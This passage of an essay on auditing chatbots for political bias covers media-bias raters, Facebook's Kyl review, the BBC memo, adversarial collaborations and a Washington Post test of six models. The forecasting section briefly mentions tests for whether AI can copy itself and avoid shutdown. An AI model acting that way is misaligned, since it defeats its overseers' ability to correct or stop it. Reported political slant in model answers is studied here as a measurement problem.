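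In February 2026, AllSides (2026) introduced a version of the panel in which reviewers don't discuss their ratings. Six reviewers independently rate 15 headlines and seven full articles, chosen at random from several days of an outlet's homepage. The first outlet rated this way was The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives who oppose Trump. AllSides moved it from Lean Right to Left, with a score of −3.57. Four reviewers rated it Left on average, and the other two, one from the left and one from the center, rated it Lean Left.

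The reviewers agreed closely, but that doesn't explain why the rating skipped two categories. The Bulwark may have changed, or reviewers may count harsh criticism of Trump as left-wing no matter who writes it. An audit team would face the same choice if a chatbot gave a conservative argument against a Republican president.

### Where the center comes from

*Bias Busters* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes companies like AllSides as believing that there is a middle where people can meet. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, told the magazine that some of them act as referees "in a game that has very few rules." The underlying criticism is that the companies assume where the center is and then measure everyone's distance from it.

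AllSides panels have equal numbers of left, center and right reviewers, and the average of their ratings determines where the center falls. A panel with only left and right reviewers could put it somewhere else. Ad Fontes ties its scale to the positions of current US elected officials, so if one party's leaders moved to the right, an unchanged article could get a different score.

Both companies are open about this. AllSides says no accurate measure of media bias exists. Otero and colleagues avoid calling the middle of their chart "neutral" or "unbiased", and explain that an article can land there because it is centrist, because it balances opposing views (even extreme ones), because it sticks to facts, or because it isn't about politics. This explanation works as long as the scores only describe where outlets stand, but not if an auditor uses zero as the passing grade for a chatbot, since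 a bland centrist opinion and a careful factual summary would both pass.

Other criticisms concern what a single rating leaves out. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) objects that fixed ratings of whole publishers overlook how slant varies by topic and over time. AllSides' editor in chief, Henry Brechter, told CJR that the current system is too confined to left and right. Ad Fontes gives extra weight to strongly biased articles when it rates an outlet, and keeps the exact formula secret. Otero and colleagues say that The New York Times skews left and The Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections. A chatbot audit that used similar weights could find a large overall slant because of a few strongly biased answers.

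Funding is another concern, since CJR reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including the Associated Press and Newsweek, whose slant it also rates. Still, both companies disclose more than many auditors do. Two media experts interviewed by Poynter (2021) praised the companies' stated methods, though one stressed that readers should also consider the quality of the reporting.

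### Facebook's review of conservative complaints

Some well-known reviews of political bias were done without a balanced team. In 2018 Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, and his law firm to look into complaints that it was biased against conservatives. According to the *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019), the team interviewed about 133 conservative individuals, organizations and lawmakers and sorted their concerns into six categories: content distribution, content rules, enforcement of the content rules, advertising rules, enforcement of the advertising rules, and the political makeup of Facebook's workforce.

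Interviewees said that Facebook had wrongly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. They also objected to a ban on ads showing medical tubes connected to a person's body, which had blocked anti-abortion ads about babies born prematurely. Facebook narrowed that ban and hired staff to work with right-of-center groups.

Kyl's review collected conservatives' complaints about Facebook but didn't measure bias. In *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias* (Bluey, 2019), Kyl said Facebook hadn't asked his team to determine whether the complaints were valid, which would have required examining the company's algorithms and decisions. The team chose people who had criticized Facebook or seemed likely to, so the interviews can't show how common the problems were. The team also didn't ask liberals the same questions, so it couldn't distinguish bias from careless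 moderation, which could have wrongly deleted many posts from both sides.

Critics on the right and left both faulted the evidence behind Facebook's audit of anti-conservative bias. Hawley (2019), in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit*, called the review a "smokescreen" and said that a real audit would give a trusted third party access to the algorithm and internal documents. MediaJustice, an advocacy group, objected in *Facebook report on anti-conservative bias promotes false narrative* that the report contained no evidence of actual bias. The group pointed instead to studies by Media Matters, a progressive organization, in which conservative posts did as well as others or better.

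Kyl replied that Facebook had wanted a candid account of what conservatives thought, and that he had provided one. That is fair, and a list of complaints can be a good source of test items. An audit team could have taken the categories in the report, collected similar posts from liberals and conservatives, and compared how often Facebook removed each group's posts.

### The dispute over the BBC memo

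In the Kyl review, everyone knew which side the investigator came from. At the BBC, the auditor's politics became part of the dispute.

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as one of two outside advisers to the BBC's editorial standards committee. After leaving, he wrote the BBC's board a memo about what he considered serious editorial failures, and in November 2025 it leaked to the Telegraph. One example was a BBC *Panorama* documentary that had joined two parts of Donald Trump's January 6, 2021 speech that were more than 50 minutes apart. The BBC apologized for the edit, and its director general and head of news resigned.

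The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, called the memo a "partial" and "personal" account, according to The Guardian's *Key questions What MPs will want to ask* (2025). MPs pressed the same point at a hearing on November 24, transcribed in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). Jeff Smith noted that an internal report quoted in the memo, by the journalist David Grossman, had called the BBC's American election coverage "generally excellent", and he suggested that Prescott had picked out the criticisms. Cameron Thomas asked about Prescott's bias and said that a company Prescott worked for had received more than £100,000 from Larry Ellison, a major Republican donor.

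Prescott described himself as a "centrist dad" and said he would have done the same if the BBC had misrepresented Kamala Harris. He said he had left out the praise because the memo was a private call to action for 14 people. He also pointed out that he had mostly quoted internal reports that the full committee had commissioned. According to Prescott, managers rejected Grossman's criticisms of the election coverage without showing that any were wrong.

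Caroline Daniel, the other outside adviser, disagreed. She told the hearing that the BBC had debated these problems seriously and been willing to act. According to The Independent, she called the memo "a personal account rather than a comprehensive review."

Prescott's politics matter much more for some of his claims than for others. Anyone can compare the documentary with a recording of the speech, so the finding about the edit holds regardless of his politics. His broader claim, that the problems had systemic causes, depends on which examples he chose and how typical they were, and a memo that lists only failures can't show how often they happened.

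Daniel and Prescott had sat on the same committee. If they had written a joint report, readers would have known which failures both accepted and where they disagreed. Instead, each side could treat the memo as a test of Prescott's character.

### Whether mixed groups judge better

A balanced team should make a finding harder to dismiss as partisan. Encouraging but indirect evidence suggests it also makes the finding more accurate.

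In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues examined more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' politics from how much each had contributed to liberal and conservative topics. Articles whose editors included a balance of committed liberals and conservatives tended to be higher quality than those with politically similar editors, and the pattern was clearest for political articles. Polarized groups also argued at greater length on the discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

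This was an observational study, so the association may partly reflect good articles attracting editors from both sides. The study also used an automated estimate of quality, which reflects things like structure and references better than neutrality. Wikipedia editors choose what to work on and can leave when they get tired of arguing, so an audit team with a deadline may behave differently. The part about rules probably applies best to audit teams, because opponents who have agreed on written standards can appeal to more than their own opinions.

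Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019) that even in single-party groups, people's answers to factual questions became more accurate after they saw what others in the group had answered. The two parties' answers also moved closer together. The researchers put more than 1,000 Americans into groups of 35 people from the same party and asked questions that tend to divide the parties. After giving a first answer, participants in the main condition saw the average answer of four others in their group and could revise their own.

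The experiment didn't compare mixed groups with one-party groups, though people sometimes cite it in debates about mixed teams. Its questions had correct numerical answers, and participants exchanged numbers, not arguments. It suggests that like-minded auditors won't necessarily make each other more biased about facts, but it provides little evidence about whether they could judge the fairness of an essay on gun control.

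An earlier experiment by Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola did use mixed groups. In 2018 they asked liberals and conservatives to forecast the extent of Arctic sea ice from a NASA graph. Both sides became more accurate after seeing each other's forecasts, and the gap between them disappeared. People learned less when the screen showed party logos or other participants' political identities. An audit team could therefore show members each other's scores without names before discussion. By contrast, AllSides' staff introduced themselves by their hometowns and political biases when a CJR reporter joined one of their meetings.

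None of these studies tested people auditing an AI system, and the two experiments dealt with facts. The studies give an audit team reasons to include both sides and write down its rules, but they don't show how much more accurate its findings would be.

### Consultation and control in AI audits

AI developers have mostly consulted people from different political camps without giving them control over the result. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* announced that the company had held several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society organizations across the political spectrum. It said the sessions were informing how OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT, but it didn't name the organizations or say what the company had changed in response. OpenAI then designed and scored its own test of political bias.

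Consultation can improve a test, since a religious conservative may spot a loaded question that nobody at the company noticed. But the company still decides whether to fix the question, as Facebook decided how to respond to Kyl. Members of a team with real power could add or reject test questions, see all the outputs, and publish a dissent that the company couldn't edit. They would also need fees that didn't depend on the result.

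No AI audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a declared cross-partisan team score the outputs and sign the finding. The closest is NewsBench, which the company Forum AI released in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a bipartisan network of former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others who defined what a good answer looks like. LLM judges then scored 12,542 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

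Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company builds its LLM judges. Staff interview experts about how they would assess an answer, turn their reasoning into criteria, and have the experts apply those criteria to real responses. When the experts disagree, staff revise the criteria and try again. They calibrate the judges only after this process, and send the hardest decisions to the expert panel and Forum AI's leadership. For NewsBench, the judges reached 86 percent agreement with the experts' consensus.

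Forum AI doesn't aim for equal numbers of experts from each party. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that a perfectly balanced "nose count" can get in the way of finding people who reason dispassionately, and that experts with public reputations have a strong reason to stay independent. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall, who advises the company, adds that evaluators should be independent of both AI companies and the government.

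Expertise matters for questions such as those about Iran's nuclear program, which most survey raters couldn't assess. But someone has to decide which experts are dispassionate, and that decision can bring in the same political assumptions that a head count is meant to expose. The 86 percent figure doesn't help here, because judges that matched the experts would also reproduce any blind spot most of them shared. Reporting agreement separately for the Republican and Democratic experts would be more informative.

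Almost a quarter of all responses failed NewsBench's neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios depend on where the experts and the judges placed the center. Forum AI also gave the chatbots two opposite claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it, and ChatGPT sided with whichever claim it received. That result depends much less on where the center is placed, because liberal and conservative auditors could both call it a failure without agreeing about voter ID.

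## Running the audit as an adversarial collaboration

Members of a cross-partisan team have different politics, but they may all expect the same result. Democrats and Republicans both saw most chatbots as left-leaning in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, so a team with members from both parties could easily agree from the start. In an adversarial collaboration, the collaborators disagree about what the study will find. Before they collect any data, they agree on the test, write down their predictions and state what each possible result would mean. The losing side then finds it harder to dismiss a test it helped design.

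### The protocol

The best-known version comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, disagreed about why people make a particular error in judging how common something is, and Barbara Mellers served as their arbiter. Kahneman had drafted a protocol, which the three revised after using it:

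1. A researcher who wants to attack a rival's work considers proposing a joint study instead. If the two are far apart, they ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter, who coordinates the work, referees disagreements and collects the data.
2. The parties agree on the details of a first study. Each names results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how they would interpret a result they don't expect. The arbiter records all this.
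3. If the parties disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
5. All the participants are authors of a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that everyone accepts. If serious disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, at a length agreed in advance.
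6. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Everyone works quickly and to fixed deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that requests for major revisions may cause serious trouble.

In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already run a similar collaboration, published in 1988.

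Their own dispute shows why each side needs a further experiment. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. One group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. Another estimated how many are bank tellers "and are" active feminists, which logically can't be a larger number. Kahneman predicted the second group would still give a larger number, while Hertwig thought the phrase "and are" was clear enough to prevent the error.

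In the first experiment, the average estimates were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. In his extra experiment, Hertwig dropped an unrelated question about high school teachers, and the estimates became 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman then added several unrelated questions in his, and the error returned, with estimates of 14.3 and 22.8. None of the three had anticipated this pattern. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about the explanation, so they published separate discussions of it.

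Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock co-founded a project that helps scholars set up such collaborations. *Keep your enemies close*, which they wrote with two colleagues in 2022, argues that open-science rules can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect a favorite theory. An auditor could likewise register every detail of a test in advance and still pick a neutral point that guarantees the result. An opponent would notice and object before the test began. *Assume a can opener*, by Clark, Isch and colleagues, proposes that each side identify the conditions under which it expects its own theory to do best.

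*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) draws on surveys or interviews with 29 participants in 13 collaborations. They recommended choosing open-minded opponents, finding an arbiter both sides trust, and writing down agreements almost as a contract. They also recommended including junior researchers, who are often less committed to either theory and can analyze the data. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analyzed the data and written up the results.

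### Gender bias in academic science

Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had published work suggesting that universities treat women scientists fairly, while Shulamit Kahn had documented inequities in economics. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023), the three reviewed research from 2000 to 2020 on tenure-track academics. They call themselves "collegial adversaries" in the preface, which is quoted in Conversable Economist (2023). Their conclusions varied by domain. The table combines their findings with details from a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal the article appeared in.

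| Domain | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | National Science Foundation data and earlier studies | Women have an advantage |
| Grants | 39 studies covering more than 2 million applications | Parity in the United States |
| Journal acceptances | 33 articles covering 410,504 submissions | Parity |
| Recommendation letters | 9 studies | Parity |
| Teaching ratings | 4 meta-analyses and many single studies | Bias against women |
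| Salary | Data from a professors' association and earlier studies | Women earn 3.6 percent less after adjustments |

People usually put the salary gap at 18 percent. The smaller figure compares men and women of similar rank, field, experience and productivity. Someone who thinks bias slows women's promotions could object that comparing people of the same rank hides part of the problem. In hiring, women had an advantage in math-intensive fields such as engineering, but in psychology and the life sciences their chances were equal to men's or slightly lower.

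Whether academia is biased against women therefore has no single answer, and each side had been right about some domains. A chatbot could likewise state facts accurately but write better essays for one political side, so auditors should agree on separate predictions for each task.

This collaboration differed from the 2001 protocol in that the three reviewed existing studies instead of designing a new one, and two of them came from the same side. It also took about five years. In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci and Williams (2026) explain that each side was convinced of its earlier position and reluctant to accept evidence against it. They think the joint findings should have ended the partisan debate, but report that critics still attack researchers who question claims of bias. Their account comes from one side of the original dispute, and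 Kahn did not co-author it.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well past $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, again with Mellers as the neutral party. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three reanalyzed Killingsworth's data, which contained about 1.7 million happiness reports that 33,391 employed adults had made on their phones.

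The parties agreed that both patterns were real, and looked for a way that both could appear in the same data. They predicted that happiness would level off only among an unhappy minority. To test this, they compared people at the same point in the happiness ranking of each income group. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level of happiness that 15 percent of an income group falls below. The slopes show how fast happiness rose with the logarithm of income:

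| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy people, happiness nearly stopped rising with income at $100,000. Near the middle of the ranking, it kept rising at about the same rate. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above $100,000, which nobody had predicted.

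Each side had made a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions that most people with high incomes answered positively, so their data could identify unhappy people but could hardly separate the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth looked only at averages, in which the leveling off among the least happy people and the faster rise among the happiest partly canceled out. An auditor who reports only a chatbot's average slant could make Killingsworth's mistake, because a leftward slant on some topics can cancel a rightward slant on others.

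Other researchers have since challenged the reconciliation. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the team took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and used a model that let happiness jump at that point. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend did not clearly fit better than a straight line. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the data compare different people at different incomes, so conclusions about what more money would do for an unhappy person need further assumptions.

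Two opponents can share an assumption that a third researcher would reject, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. Arslan could not check the original reports because the team had released only averages for each person. An audit team should publish every prompt, reply and rating so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

### Forecasters who still disagreed about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the 11 "concerned" participants were experts in relevant fields, as were two of the 11 skeptics. The other nine skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on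 the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the typical pair of opponents.

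The groups began from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction, and it put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

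Early forecasting results haven't shown whom to trust either. In a larger tournament that preceded this project, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Adversarial collaborators often hold on to their views. Kahneman's lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* has the motto "People don't change their minds." Of the 29 participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. None said the results supported the other side more than their own. Nelson Cowan and colleagues, who spent several years on a joint study of memory, write in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* that researchers rarely give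 up their theories, but that the theories become more alike because they must explain the same growing body of evidence.

An audit has an advantage over the AI risk project because auditors can see how a chatbot answers a question immediately, rather than waiting until 2100 for an outcome.

### An audit designed by opponents

Isch and colleagues list 17 published adversarial collaborations, none of them about political bias in AI. They ran their main search in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the list is weak evidence about more recent work. Researchers have used the method on other political questions. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, tested rival theories about which political groups are slowest to change their beliefs when they see evidence, in two American studies with 6,181 participants.

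Suppose two groups disagree about whether a chatbot is politically biased. The critics expect it to favor the left on contested questions. The defenders accept that earlier audits found a leftward slant, but they attribute it to facts that happen to suit the left and to the auditors' choice of test items. Either group could include liberals and conservatives. Both groups trust a statistician with no ties to the developer, and she agrees to be the arbiter.

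The main test uses paired prompts on questions of value. Each group nominates 120 pairs on topics where it expects the results to support its view. The critics might choose affirmative action and immigration enforcement, while the defenders might choose nuclear power and zoning, where they think the chatbot treats conservative positions at least as well as liberal ones. Each group then vetoes 20 of the other's pairs without having to give a reason, which leaves 100 from each. The arbiter also tests the vetoed pairs and reports those results separately.

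Both lists are one-sided by design, so the arbiter also draws 400 topics at random from votes in Congress on which most Democrats opposed most Republicans. Neither group can veto any of these topics on its own. Before the draw, experts from both parties remove topics on which the evidence clearly favors one position, because an AI might be justified in giving that position better help.

A separate test covers 200 factual claims that left-leaning and right-leaning experts both consider settled. The correct answer suits the left for 100 claims and the right for the other 100, and the two halves are about equally difficult. Each group of experts nominates 50 claims of each kind.

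Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans then compare the two replies in each pair. They don't know which chatbot wrote the replies, who nominated the pair or what anyone predicted, but they can see which position each reply supports. They rate each pair from −2 (much better help for the left) to +2 (much better help for the right). A pair counts as unequal if its party-balanced mean rating is at least 0.5 from zero. The tilt is the percentage of pairs in which the left got better help minus the percentage in which the right did. For the factual claims, scorers who don't know the predictions compare the chatbot's answers with the experts' key.

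Before the arbiter collects any replies, both groups sign these predictions:

| Test | Critics' prediction | Defenders' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' 100 pairs | Tilt to the left | Tilt to the left |
| Defenders' 100 pairs | Smaller tilt to the left | No tilt, or a tilt to the right |
| 400 random pairs | Tilt to the left of at least 10 points | No tilt |
| 200 factual claims | Error rate at least 10 points higher when the right's answer is correct | Equal error rates |

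Both groups expect a tilt on the critics' own pairs, so finding one wouldn't favor either view. The random pairs are the best test between the two views. If 30 percent of them are unequal, the tilt has a margin of error of about 5 points. Suppose the left gets better help in 84 of the 400 pairs and the right in 36. The tilt is (84 − 36) / 400 = 12 points, with a plausible range of 7 to 17. That result counts against the defenders, because the range excludes zero and neither the evidence nor the auditors' choice of topics easily explains it. A tilt of 2 points, with a range of about −3 to 7, counts against the critics because the range excludes 10. A tilt of 5 points would be compatible with both predictions.

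The factual claims work the same way. If the chatbot makes 6 errors when the left's answer is correct and 18 when the right's answer is correct, the result counts against the defenders. Totals of 6 and 8 would count against the critics. The results may also support the critics on one measure and the defenders on the other. A tilt of 12 points with nearly equal error rates would mean that the chatbot is politically biased when it helps people argue but not when it states facts.

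Each group can then request one more test. Defenders who lost might suspect that the raters had rewarded emotional writing, and ask new raters to judge only the quality of the arguments. Critics who lost might suspect that the chatbot had answered differently because the prompts looked like a test, and ask for prompts closer to ordinary conversations. The arbiter should set a deadline of a few weeks, because the developer may soon replace the model.

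### Objections to the method

An audit like this would take a lot of time and effort. Most of the participants surveyed by Isch and colleagues found their collaborations harder than other projects. Ceci told PsyPost, in *Study challenges the conventional wisdom about anti-women gender biases in STEM*, that he and Williams had moved on from the subject after five years because they felt they deserved a respite. If an audit took that long, the chatbot would be obsolete well before it was finished.

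The collaborators can design a test once and use it on many models, with new random topics each time, so the effort is spread over many audits. Much of the work also replaces arguments that would otherwise come after publication. Of the 29 participants, 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. That figure is probably too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered the survey. Language models may reduce the work, and Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe using AI this way in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. In an audit of political bias, though, an AI assistant could bring its own slant into the design. A government deciding whether to cancel a large contract might need a full adversarial collaboration, but a company checking a minor update doesn't.

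The opponents may also be unrepresentative. The AI risk project found its concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, so other worried experts might have argued differently. In an audit, a developer could pick a critic who gives in easily. Even an excellent opponent can't speak for everyone on that side. Deaton took no part in the work on income and happiness, and the article warns readers not to assume he endorses it.

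To reduce this problem, each camp can choose its own representatives, and the arbiter can publish the names of those who declined. People who suspect their theory is weak may be the least willing to join, so Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting peripheral collaborators of a theory's main proponents instead. The arbiter can also show the design to well-known critics and defenders before the test and publish their objections. A critic who approved the design will find it harder to reject the result.

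Opponents may also compromise on a test that neither can lose. If each group vetoed every topic that worried it, only bland topics would remain and the chatbot would look fair. The limit on vetoes and the random topics make this harder. The arbiter can also check whether the test can detect bias. She could take 40 pairs of equally good essays and delete the best argument from the left's essay in 20 pairs and from the right's in the other 20. If the raters miss most of these changes, a finding of no tilt is only weak evidence that the chatbot is fair. If they notice the changes mainly when the left's essay is weaker, the ratings are slanted.

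No test can settle a dispute about values. Even if both groups accept that the tilt is 12 points, a defender may still believe that a chatbot should give more help to arguments she considers humane. Mellers and colleagues didn't regard continuing disagreement as failure, and their protocol lets each side publish its own conclusions. The defender can use hers to argue that equal help is the wrong standard, while agreeing with the critics about what the chatbot does.

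## Checking how far the auditor's own choices shaped the result

Even opponents who design an audit together must make many small choices, such as how long the replies may be and which questions to leave out. Most auditors make these choices alone. Two disputes from 2026 show how much the results can depend on them. In one, a critic reran a newspaper's test of chatbots and got a figure for ChatGPT's model that was one-fifth of the newspaper's. In the other, social scientists disagree about whether researchers' politics affect their findings, and the answer depends partly on how they classify four teams.

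### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models the 30 political questions from the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post turned personalization off, told the models to answer in 30 words, and checked that their answers were consistent. A reporter then marked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

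| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80 percent | 3 percent | 17 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 percent | 7 percent | 23 percent |
| Arya (Gab) | 50 percent | 3 percent | 47 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43 percent | 0 percent | 57 percent |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40 percent | 33 percent | 27 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7 percent | 0 percent | 93 percent |

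The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, mostly gave left-leaning arguments when it took one side.

The left-only share exceeds the right-only share by 7 points for both Grok and Gemini, but Grok took one side on 22 of the 30 questions and Gemini did so on only two. A reader who saw only the difference between the two shares would think the models were equally balanced.

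Google told the Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favor no ideology. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab did not respond. Anthropic's reply is compatible with the Post's result, because Anthropic's paired prompts test whether Claude helps equally when users ask for either side, while the Post tested which side Claude volunteers. The Post also disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, but there is no sign that this helped OpenAI, whose model had the most one-sided result.

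The Post in effect treated answers that give both sides as neutral, which rewards a model for finding something to say in favor of any position. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument for doing so, saying that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The Post counted that answer as balanced. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could give it equal standing only by treating facts or basic rights as optional.

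### A rerun with different instructions

A critic then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the results, code and data online. The critic is probably John-Clark Levin, because parts of the reanalysis match his essay *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (Levin, 2023) almost word for word. Levin is head of research at Kurzweil Technologies, according to The Free Press (*John-Clark Levin*).

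The critic got similar results with the Post's own instructions. In the Post's test, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The share was 62.0 percent when the critic removed the 30-word limit, and 34.0 percent when the critic also removed the rest of the system prompt, which told the model to write at a ninth-grade level and avoid the first person, among other things. When the critic also dropped what the reanalysis calls fringe questions, the share was 15.8 percent, and 81.1 percent of the answers gave both sides. Claude's share was 43.3 percent in the Post's test and 38.0 percent in the critic's repeat of it. With the same three changes, it fell to 16.7 percent, then 9.3 percent, then zero.

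A 30-word answer has little room for a second side, and few users ask for answers that short. The limit shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one. But the Post's 80 percent figure applies to answers under that limit, not to ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

The effect of the other instructions is harder to explain. The critic tested them separately, and the one telling the model not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the reading level. Perhaps the word "essay" leads a model to argue for one side. The differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error, so this is only a guess. Still, an auditor could easily write such a sentence without suspecting that it might have a political effect.

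### Which questions count as fringe

The critic kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favored its left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored its right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquering territory. The critic also objected that the Post treated banning labor unions and calling Russia an ally as right-leaning answers, when most Republicans would not want to do either.

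The filter makes sense, because a model that rejects a position most Republicans also reject isn't siding with Democrats. But it had a large effect on the result. The published percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model in each unfiltered version of the rerun, or five per question, and 95 after filtering. If so, the filter removed 11 of the 30 questions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 36 of the 55 answers to the removed questions (65 percent) and in 15 of the 95 answers to the others (16 percent). Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 14 answers, all to removed questions.

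This step changed the set of questions but not the models' answers. The critic also set the threshold after the Post had published its results. A threshold of 20 or 40 percent might have been just as easy to defend, so an auditor who uses such a filter should publish the result at several thresholds.

### The slant that remained

Most people wouldn't call a model neutral if it always mentioned both sides but recommended the left's policy every time, yet it would get a perfect score on the Post's test.

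The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers under stricter rules. Even without the Post's instructions or the fringe questions, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left. Judged as a whole, 67.4 percent were left of center, though only 10.5 percent were solidly left. In 21.1 percent, GPT-5.5 gave right-leaning arguments no substantial consideration. Claude leaned left less often, with 29.5 percent of its answers showing some preference for the left and 15.8 percent left of center overall.

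The critic concludes that the Post greatly exaggerated a real slant. That is fair if the complaint is that ChatGPT hides conservative arguments, but the reanalysis mostly confirms that GPT-5.5's answers tend to favor the left. Some of that preference may come from how the questions were worded. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or whether academic freedom should prevail, which makes the conservative side sound opposed to academic freedom.

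The dispute has little to do with how the Post's reporter read the answers, because GPT-5.6 Sol gave 178 of the 180 answers the same label as the reporter did. The stricter scores are less certain, because it is harder to judge whether an answer shows "some preference" than whether it mentions an argument, and because both judges came from the companies whose models the critic was testing.

The critic, Levin, also had opinions about the outcome. In the reanalysis, he accuses the Post of reinforcing a false story that President Trump tells about AI companies. In his 2023 essay, he called himself a "friendly critic" of the right rather than a member of it, and he considered ChatGPT's skew at the time "very mild". Someone who expects a mild slant has more reason to look for flaws that exaggerate it than for flaws that understate it. All three of his changes to the Post's test lowered the figure.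 That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and he did publish the 72.6 percent. But a critic with the opposite expectation might have tried other changes, such as asking each model for a single recommendation.

### Whether researchers' politics predict their findings

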